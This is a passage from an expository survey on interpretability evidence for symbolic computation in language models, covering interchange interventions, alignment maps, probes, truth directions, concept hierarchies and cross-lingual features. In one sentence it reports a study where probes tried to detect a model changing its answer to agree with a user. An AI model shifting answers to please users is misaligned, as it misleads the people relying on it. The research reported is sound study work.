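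They also note that T5 might handle new letters by comparing the vectors of two tokens number by number, which they count as a non-symbolic explanation. One could reply that a comparison that works for any two vectors *is* a rule about all letters, much as Marcus counts a connection with a weight of 1 as an operation over a variable. To make progress, researchers have to find out how the model compares the vectors and for which inputs the comparison works.

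### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a match between a network and an algorithm in which changing a part of one has the same effect as changing the matching part of the other. To test for it, researchers take a value from one run of the algorithm, insert it into another run, and do the same in the network. For the addition algorithm, this gives:

- inputs (1, 2, 4): s = 3, output 7
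- inputs (5, 3, 1): s = 8, output 9
- inputs (1, 2, 4) with s = 8 inserted: output 8 + 4 = 12

The researcher uses activation patching to copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds s from the run on (5, 3, 1) into the run on (1, 2, 4). If the network carries out the algorithm and the researcher has found the right part, the network outputs 12. If the part has no effect, the output stays at 7. If the researcher has copied c along with s, the output is 9.

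This kind of test, an interchange intervention, can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. An algorithm that computes t = b + c and then a + t also outputs 7 on (1, 2, 4) and 9 on (5, 3, 1). But its value of t for (5, 3, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4, and inserting that into the run on (1, 2, 4) gives 1 + 4 = 5.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's output equals the algorithm's:

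accuracy = trials in which the two outputs agree / all trials

If the network agrees with the algorithm in 930 of 1,000 trials, its accuracy is 93 per cent. This figure should be compared with a baseline, because guessing would give 50 per cent in a task with two equally common answers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general definition. It requires a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm such that, for every permitted intervention,

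translation of (network run with the intervention) = algorithm run with the matching intervention

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this condition alone does not specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, does so by assigning each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small network they built by hand. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. Both neurons are at zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The two neurons together represent the variable "x₁ equals x₂", which neither represents alone.

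An intervention can succeed even if the network never computes s. If part of an activation holds a and b separately, and the network later adds all three numbers in a single step, then moving 5 and 3 across together also produces 12. A researcher can check for this by comparing that part of the activation on the inputs (5, 3, 1) and (6, 2, 1). If it holds only s, it should be the same for both.

### Finding a variable that no neuron holds

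Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Suppose two neurons hold s along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to it. The activations are then:

- for (1, 2, 4), with s = 3 and c = 4: (−1.4, 4.8)
- for (5, 3, 1), with s = 8 and c = 1: (4.0, 7.0)

Copying the first neuron's value from the run on (5, 3, 1) into the run on (1, 2, 4) gives the activations (4.0, 4.8). Their components along the two directions are s = 6.24 and c = −0.32, so a network that adds them outputs 5.92. Copying the second neuron's value instead gives an output of 10.08. To get 12, the researcher has to replace only the component along (0.6, 0.8), which gives the activations (1.6, 8.8), or s = 8 and c = 4.

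The alignment map is the function that matches each variable to a part of an activation. Here it is a rotation, which describes the same two numbers along new axes. In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers commonly learn them with distributed alignment search. This method starts with arbitrary directions, performs many interchange interventions, and adjusts the directions until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The researchers then measure accuracy on input pairs not used for fitting.

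Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought. The network is given two pairs of objects and must determine whether both pairs have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or different in both. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these intermediate results, but they found a match after rotating the activations within a layer.

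### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation, or linear at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. If the map can be any reversible function on each layer, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

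- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough, with its layers in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm a place.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable assumptions in practice, although the third can fail for models with very large vocabularies.

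This result holds because an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can label the activation for (1, 2, 4) with s = 3 even if the network never adds 1 and 2. When the researcher changes the label to s = 8, the map can convert the new label into an activation that makes the later layers output 12. The map has then done the addition, so the intervention reveals nothing about how the network adds.

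Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such maps. In their task, two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango, Kristi then gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two names is repeated as the giver, and it outputs the other name. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. Accuracy reached 100 per cent at every model size for untrained models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

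The 410-million-parameter model began to show an ability to do the task about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer alignment map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, including before that point. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly alongside the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

A rotation avoids the theorem because it can only select directions, not look up the right answer for each input. Whether two objects are equal isn't a linear function of the objects, so if swapping a single fixed direction switches "equal" and "different" across many new inputs, the network must have compared the objects. Addition is an exception because a direction can pick out the sum of two numbers that the network stores separately, so comparing (5, 3, 1) with (6, 2, 1) matters even when the map is linear.

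But restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, which is the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false for some variable, the test can miss an algorithm that the network does carry out. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store which symbol occurred as the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence as the vector's length, so no fixed direction encodes the place. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear code, but most researchers have looked only for linear ones. A more flexible map could avoid this problem, but a sufficiently flexible one will find the algorithm in any network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, and they note that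 the older debate about how complex a probe may be did not settle the question either.

### Interventions that create unnatural activations

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a rotation, which is a linear map, can produce a match with a variable that doesn't affect the behaviour. In its example, a model uses the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural, to choose the verb form. The subject's gender doesn't affect that choice, so no alignment map should make gender appear to control it.

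Suppose, however, that one neuron encodes gender, as 0 for male and 2 for female, and that later layers do not use it. Another direction encodes number, as 0 for singular and 1 for plural, and determines the verb form. "The boy" is then (0, 0) and "the girl" is (2, 0). If the alignment map uses the diagonal between the two directions, the component of (2, 0) along it is (1, 1). Inserting this component into the run on "the boy" produces the activation (1, 1), so the model outputs a plural verb although both subjects are singular. The intervention changes the verb because the diagonal combines the unused gender neuron with the direction that determines the verb form.

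No subject in this example produces the activation (1, 1), because the neuron for gender is always at 0 or 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range. Some of these departures are harmless, such as those in directions that the next layer multiplies by zero. Others switch on pathways that are inactive in normal use, so the output may confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

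According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect of inactive pathways, but Wu and colleagues disputed that it was common in practice. The paper also notes that an earlier method for keeping activations close to natural ones reduces departures in general but does not target the damaging ones. In the addition task, a simple check is to compare the activation after the intervention with the activation from a run on the inputs (5, 3, 4), which naturally produce the same state, s = 8 and c = 4. The two activations should be similar.

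### When several algorithms fit

Even with simple maps, there can be more than one match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough that the possible explanations can be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms compute this function. For example, one checks that at least one input is true and that not both are, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

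Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network. They found 159 ways of matching groups of neurons to intermediate variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm. They also tried the reverse order, first finding parts of the network that could do the whole task alone and then looking for interpretations of their neurons. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

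The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of all the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues say their networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would. A function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, which leaves few interventions that could distinguish between algorithms. Richer tasks allow more such interventions, as when inserting s gives 12 and inserting t gives 5.

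An intervention study therefore supports the claim that a network is consistent with an algorithm under a certain map. To claim that the network uses this algorithm and no other, researchers would also have to show that the alternatives fail. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, instead of looking for a single true one.

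### From implementation to explanation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that, on a naive definition of implementation, nearly any physical object implements nearly any computation, because one can always map the object's states to the computation's. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the computation's. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger form of Putnam and Searle's argument, since it applies even when the causal relations match.

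They accept the conclusion. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted translation, such as a rotation. If every translation is permitted, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. But they hold that few of these implementations explain anything. A successful match is enough for someone interested only in a fixed set of inputs to one fixed network. People almost always want to know what the system will do with untried inputs, though, and a contrived translation doesn't help them predict that.

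Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by checking whether the items in each pair match and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the intermediate state represented at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

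A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They fitted a flexible map on one set of names, and its accuracy was low on different names. The map had learned facts about particular names, not a general way to exchange the variable. This is the most relevant kind of failure for symbolic reasoning, because a rule with variables has to work for any name.

Geiger and colleagues also list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. In the addition task, suppose the network outputs 10 for (5, 3, 1). If a researcher finds that the activation wrongly holds s = 9, the algorithm explains the mistake, because 9 + 1 = 10, while an account that fits only the correct answers could not explain it.

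### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

If an account must generalise to count as an explanation, then researchers should use their accounts to make predictions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer correctly after irrelevant changes to its prompts. In one task the model had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and replacing dollars with lira lowered its accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent.

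Huang and colleagues' most successful method, an intervention, copies the activation that holds a variable of the algorithm from the new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as they would under the algorithm, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the change of currency, the best version of the intervention method scored 0.86, while the model's confidence in its answer scored at most 0.63. The intervention method scored highest in eight of the ten kinds of change.

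However, activations with a strong causal effect did not always predict whether the answer would be right. Some in early layers had nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. On multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, where nobody knows the full algorithm, the method had no clear advantage over confidence in the unaltered setting.

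A prediction about a network's behaviour can also be correct when the expected cause is absent. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings were compatible with both a counting rule, which requires as many closing as opening parentheses, and a nesting rule, which also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary strings, but on strings like ")(" some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few used neither rule and went by the first parenthesis alone.

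Some attention heads responded to places where a closing parenthesis came too early. Networks that had such heads on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule. An attention pattern can reliably predict that a network follows a rule without being part of the mechanism that applies it, so a claim about symbolic computation also needs evidence about the mechanism.

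For difficult reasoning, prediction from internals is at an early stage. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on olympiad mathematics. Participants receive a problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model would also solve variants, such as the same triangle problem with different side lengths. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the activations was right 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69 per cent. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 points, so the probe's result is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

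### A graded list of tests

These results suggest six tests for the claim that a network carries out a symbolic algorithm. They are ordered roughly from easy to hard, but a network can pass a later test without passing an earlier one, as the attention patterns for parentheses show.

1. Decodable: a probe recovers the value of a variable, such as s, from activations on new inputs.
2. Causal: exchanging that value between runs changes the output as the algorithm predicts, with a simple alignment map and with activations that also occur naturally.
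3. Content-independent: the same map works for names and values that played no part in fitting it, including invented names.
4. Usable in new combinations: the network can put a known value in a role where it never occurred during training, and later steps still use it correctly.
5. Predictive out-of-distribution: the account forecasts which unfamiliar inputs the network will get right and what mistakes it will make on the others.
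6. Reliable when steps are chained: the result of one step serves as the input to the next, and errors stay rare enough for long derivations.

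## What reading linear directions shows

Most of the interpretable structure researchers have found in language models consists of linear directions. The evidence mainly concerns the first two tests above. Researchers read a property from an activation, then alter the activation to see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Finding a direction and adding it

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both yield directions. A probe's direction is the vector whose dot product with an activation is high when the text has the property being probed for. A sparse autoencoder's directions are the entries in its dictionary. A third method, the difference of means, takes the average activation for one group of texts and subtracts the average for another, so it requires no training.

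Suppose the activations for true statements average (4, 3) and those for false statements average (1, −1). The difference of means is r = (3, 4). Adding r to (1, −1) gives (4, 3), so later layers receive what they would normally receive for a true statement. This is called steering, and researchers usually multiply r by an adjustable strength:

steered activation = h + strength × r

They can also remove the feature by subtracting each activation's component along r. Here the unit vector along r is (0.6, 0.8). The true average has a component of 4.8 along it, and the false average has a component of −0.2. Subtracting these components leaves both averages at (1.12, −0.84).

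The best vector for reading a feature from a model's activations may not be the best one to add to them. Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that activations are sums of feature vectors and that dot products can recover the features. Steering relies on the first claim and probing on the second. In the earlier tensor product example, the vector (1, −0.75) recovered the subject exactly, although the code used (1, 0) for the subject.

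### What a probe's score is worth

A flexible probe may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Control tasks check for this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the control task, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Probes can also be accurate on networks with random weights, because the activations still preserve much of the input.

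Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds that a score means little without knowing which scores were possible. The floor is the best score obtainable from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best obtainable from the full input:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. When the test data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share it recovered of the range between floor and ceiling rose slightly, from 78 to 82 per cent, because the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The lower score was therefore not evidence that the representation had deteriorated. Garg also re-examined four influential claims that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth, and the demographics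 of their users. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained the evidence for others.

### Truth directions and logical operators

Truth is the most relevant property for logic, because "not", "and" and "or" are rules about truth values. If a model represents truth in general, a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" should also work on "Paris is not in Australia". The studies below score probes by the chance that they rank a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

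In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated ones. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. In the stronger models, different kinds of probe performed about equally well, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes. When they gave the 8B model random weights, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a topic where they had scored 1.0 with the trained weights.

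The result also depends on the layer, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their probes for affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4, but scored close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. They classified "Paris is not in Australia" as false, as one would expect if they detected only whether the city and country belonged together. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, and one that doesn't reverse explained about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse explained more. Bao and colleagues read the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, which may partly explain their two failures.

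For simple statements, the model has accounted for "not" by its middle layers, and a probe can read the result. The probe does not show how the model computed that result, which could come from a general operation on truth values or from something specific to sentences about cities.

The evidence on "and" and "or" is weaker than it looks. All the probes that Bao and colleagues trained on single statements scored above 0.5 on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B, though disjunctions were harder on three topics. Poulis and colleagues also found good transfer to conjunctions. But probes could score well even if the activation only recorded how many of the two parts are true. "P and Q" is true only when that number is 2, and "P or Q" is false only when it is 0, so within each kind of sentence the number is always higher for true sentences than for false ones. It does not distinguish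 "and" from "or". A stricter test would mix both kinds of sentence and use a single cut-off. If exactly one part is true, the conjunction should fall below the cut-off and the disjunction above it.

Probes transferred poorly when judging a statement required intermediate results. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the direction learned from the shorter lists mostly missed. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out length as a cause. They did not check whether the models, which had at most 9 billion parameters, could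 judge these statements correctly in their own answers.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) included statements of logic in its data, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between these and four other kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, fictional and ethical. The probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them, so the activations contain a general truth direction. However, steering along it slightly reduced performance, while steering along directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers. The general direction may record truth without helping to produce true answers. The model may also have seen textbook laws of logic during training,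 so a probe's success in classifying them does not show that the model can apply them to new premises.

### A direction for reasoning itself

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring recall. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large exam-style collection needed, and its ratings agreed closely with human ratings of a sample. Hong and colleagues then computed differences of means at the last token of the question in eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

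An activation's component along the direction rose with the rating, with rank correlations of 0.840 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 in Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary. The direction worked across school subjects and for questions in several languages, so it probably doesn't depend on a few telltale words. Adding it improved answers to reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved answers to recall questions.

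The researchers chose whether to add or subtract the direction according to the type of question, and tuned the strength on separate questions. This supports a causal role for the direction, but it acts like a switch. Two problems with different premises and conclusions can have the same value along it, so it can't represent the steps from premises to conclusion.

### Categories and hierarchies

The way concepts are arranged as vectors can make some inferences automatic. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent a concept such as "bird" as the vector for "animal" plus a second vector at right angles to it. For example, let "animal" be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "fish" (2, −1). The first number is 2 for all three, so anything that registers as a bird also registers as an animal, without a separate rule. Steering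 from bird to fish changes only the second number. The researchers tested this structure on the vectors that Gemma and LLaMA-3 use to score possible next tokens.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles are trivial in high-dimensional spaces, where random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. The paper's forum version reports the same pattern for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and even for groups of random words.

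Hierarchies leave a more specific trace in word vectors, but word co-occurrence can account for it. Words closer together in a taxonomy tend to occur near each other in text. From this, Nava and Wyart (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that the main axes of variation among the vectors should separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. In their example, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order both in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on its neighbours in text. Since word2vec performs no inference, finding this geometry in a language model is not evidence of a mechanism for reasoning about categories.

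In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such information. They fitted linear maps from a model's activation for an item, such as Tokyo, to its later activation for the parent, Japan, and inverted the maps to get a direction for each parent. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced one parent's direction with another's, such as France's with Germany's in the activation for Paris, the new parent became more probable than the old one in 56 per cent of cases. Random directions of the same length did so in 0.14 per cent.

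Directions that worked well for reading did not always work well for steering. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, they identified 80 per cent of parents, but steering with them changed only 12 per cent of predictions. The readings could also contradict each other. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia, and dolphins among both cetaceans and fish. The model had answered these questions correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the contradictions do not show that it had the facts wrong. But a program that derived each ancestor from the one below would not produce such contradictions. A more direct test changes only an item's parent and checks its higher ancestors, like changing Bob's parent and then asking for Bob's grandparent. Sakata and colleagues found that the ancestors sometimes changed consistently, but success varied across domains and models.

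### Geometry and inference in a reversal task

The experiments so far mostly concern facts that a model learned in training. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a task whose rule the model has to work out from the text. On each trial, the model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chooses left or right. The text then gives the correct response and a reward. Every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct responses reverse without warning. A learner that stores each word separately then has to relearn all four, but one that infers a hidden context can make one mistake and get the other words right.

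Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first new word after the mistake was above chance. This held for 16.2 per cent of valid sessions in the open models they tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and was more common in larger models. They then compared the activations in sessions with and without inference, using three measures:

- Decoding accuracy is how well a linear classifier identifies the current context.
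- Cross-condition generalisation is how well a classifier trained on some words identifies the context for other words.
- The parallelism score is the average cosine between the shifts that a change of context causes for different words. It is 1 if every word's activation shifts in the same direction.

| Measure of context | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
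| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

Clearer context geometry was associated with correct inference, most strongly in the higher layers. Classifiers could identify the word almost perfectly in sessions with and without inference. Even in sessions without inference, they could identify the context about 90 per cent of the time just before a new word appeared, so having this information was not enough for correct inference. Larger models inferred more often and tended to have clearer context geometry, so model size may explain part of the association.

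Two training experiments tested for a causal link between parallel shifts and inference. In the first, ordinary next-token training on other sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1 per cent and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638. In the second, Zeng and Wang trained models only to make the shifts parallel, not to predict the sequences, and the share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 per cent. Applying this second kind of training to the higher layers raised accuracy on the first new word by 21 percentage points, while applying it to the lower layers raised accuracy by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

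The second experiment is the better evidence that geometry helps, but its training grouped activations by their true context, so it also taught the models which hidden variable mattered. The task is limited too, with only one variable that takes two values. The two contexts alternate over 10 to 16 blocks of trials per session, so after the first few blocks the model can look back at how each word behaved in the other context. To score well, the model has to recognise which of two known situations applies, but it doesn't have to carry out a derivation with several steps.

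### A predicate without arguments

A direction works like a one-place logical predicate, such as "is true" or "is an animal". It can apply to many inputs, including new ones, and a rule could use it as a condition. Later layers can read it with a single dot product.

The rule itself needs more than linear directions. "Parent" has two arguments, so a direction for parenthood does not specify who is whose parent, and adding more directions does not restore the order. Directions also leave out scope. If P is true and Q is false, "not (P and Q)" is true and "(not P) and Q" is false, although both contain a negation, a conjunction, a true part and a false part. A list of these features cannot determine the answer without a record of what the negation applies to. Finally, a direction has no effect until some component responds to it, and the rule may be in that component.

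A model may also compute things that don't correspond to any feature a person could name. The evidence that many features are directions does not show that all of a model's computation consists of such features. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only as part of the program and corresponds to nothing in the input. If a model had such a counter, reading the texts in which it was strong might not reveal its function. A network could also make only legal knight moves in chess without any vector that represents the rule, because the rule could be spread across many weights.

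Larger feature dictionaries may even hide structure. A model that combines three colours with three shapes needs six features, but a sparse autoencoder with enough entries can list all nine combinations, such as "red circle", as separate features. The longer list describes each activation more directly but leaves out the parts that the model recombines. Models also represent some properties in several dimensions, for example by placing numbers on circles and helices.

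### Boleda's synthesis

The linguist Gemma Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that language is partly regular and partly fuzzy, and that models trained on it learn both symbolic and graded processing. Networks can do both because many of their components are non-linear. The sigmoid function, for example, changes gradually for inputs near zero but is almost exactly 0 or 1 for inputs far from zero.

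Boleda calls a process near-symbolic if a small part of the network has a causal role in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. For example, in a translation network that predates transformers, changing a single neuron turned the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" from the feminine "las partes interesadas" into the masculine "los partidos interesados". The article, noun and adjective changed together, and the new phrase was also correct, although it refers to political parties. In BERT, an early transformer, one attention head links "its" to the noun it belongs to, even with five tokens between them.

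Other parts of these networks are much less clearly organized. According to one analysis that Boleda cites, about 90 per cent of the attention heads in a small GPT-2 model respond to several unrelated properties. When researchers disable a head with a known function, other heads may take over its function. Boleda regards the remaining 10 per cent as significant because nothing forces a head to have only one function.

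Boleda's definition requires a localised part with a causal role, but not variables or rules that work for any content. The gender neuron meets it by controlling one grammatical property with two values. Boleda admits the definition is fuzzy, and quotes a reviewer's objection that nobody has yet shown that these mechanisms scale to the general rules and logical inferences of symbolic systems. Boleda replies with early evidence that models reuse components across tasks. For example, the same addition circuitry in Claude 3.5 Haiku operates in very different contexts.

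## What comparing languages shows

A cross-lingual feature responds to the same meaning in several languages. The English "small", the French "petit" and the Chinese "小" have no tokens in common, so a feature that is active for all three can't depend on spelling. In this respect it resembles a symbol, which is also independent of the words that express it. A program that converts all three words to one symbol needs only one version of each rule about size. If a model's cross-lingual features work the same way, a rule it learned from English text could apply to French text without further training.

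Training could also produce such features without any rules, because words with the same meaning occur in similar contexts in every language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests the extreme case of models that each learned a single language and shared no parameters. A learned map between two models' activations still transferred factual content from one to the other, so some of the common structure comes from the texts. To find out whether a model applies rules to these features, researchers have to study how it uses them.

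### The antonym example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They approximated the model's feed-forward networks with a transcoder, a network that reproduces their output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then calculated how strongly the active features influence each other and the answer, and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

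At the word "small", early features respond to size. At the last position of the prompt, features in the middle layers respond to the request for an opposite. These antonym features change where attention heads attend, and features for largeness become active. Other features detect the language, for example from an opening quotation mark in a French context, and activate output features for that language. The model then outputs "big" or its French or Chinese equivalent.

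The features for size, antonyms and largeness are mostly the same in all three languages, while those that detect and produce a language are specific to it. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

Lindsey and colleagues could replace each part of the computation separately:

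| Part | Position | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last position, middle layers | Synonym features for antonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | The word "small", early layers | Heat features for size features | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | Last position, first few layers | Another language's detection features | The antonym of "small" in that language |

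The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The model therefore represents the operation separately from the operand, much as a program separates a function from its argument.

However, the experiment tested only two operations and two operands, all of them common in text. Antonyms don't follow from a general rule, so even a symbolic program would look them up in a table. The model may have one such table for all languages, with the operation and operand together selecting an entry, rather than a rule with variables. The method can't show how the antonym features and "small" lead to "large", because that step depends on attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed.

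The synonym swap also required unnaturally strong activations. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their usual strength, and the answers changed at about four times the usual strength. They estimate that their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

To measure sharing more broadly, Anthropic recorded which features were active on paragraphs and their translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. This measure shows that the proportion of shared features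 grows with scale, but not how the model uses them.

### Separating a concept from its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a concept and its language can vary independently. In one of their examples, Llama 2 7B translates "book" from German to Italian in one prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in another. They copied the activation at the last position of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time:

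- Up to layer 11, the answer was still the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it was "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- In later layers, it was "libro", the Italian word for "book".

The answer "limone" combines the concept from one prompt with the language of the other. At those layers, the copied activation already determined the output language but not the concept.

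This result still allowed two explanations. The model might represent concepts independently of language, or it might have a separate vector for each concept in each language. If the activation for a concept is c + lᵢ, where c stands for the concept and lᵢ for language i, then averaging it over five languages gives

c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

When Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's vectors from five languages and inserted the average at the word to be translated, the correct translation became more probable than with a vector from a single language. The concept therefore survives the averaging, whereas five unrelated vectors would produce a mixture that the model couldn't translate. They found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B, but they tested only simple concepts.

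### Shared grammar and shared operations

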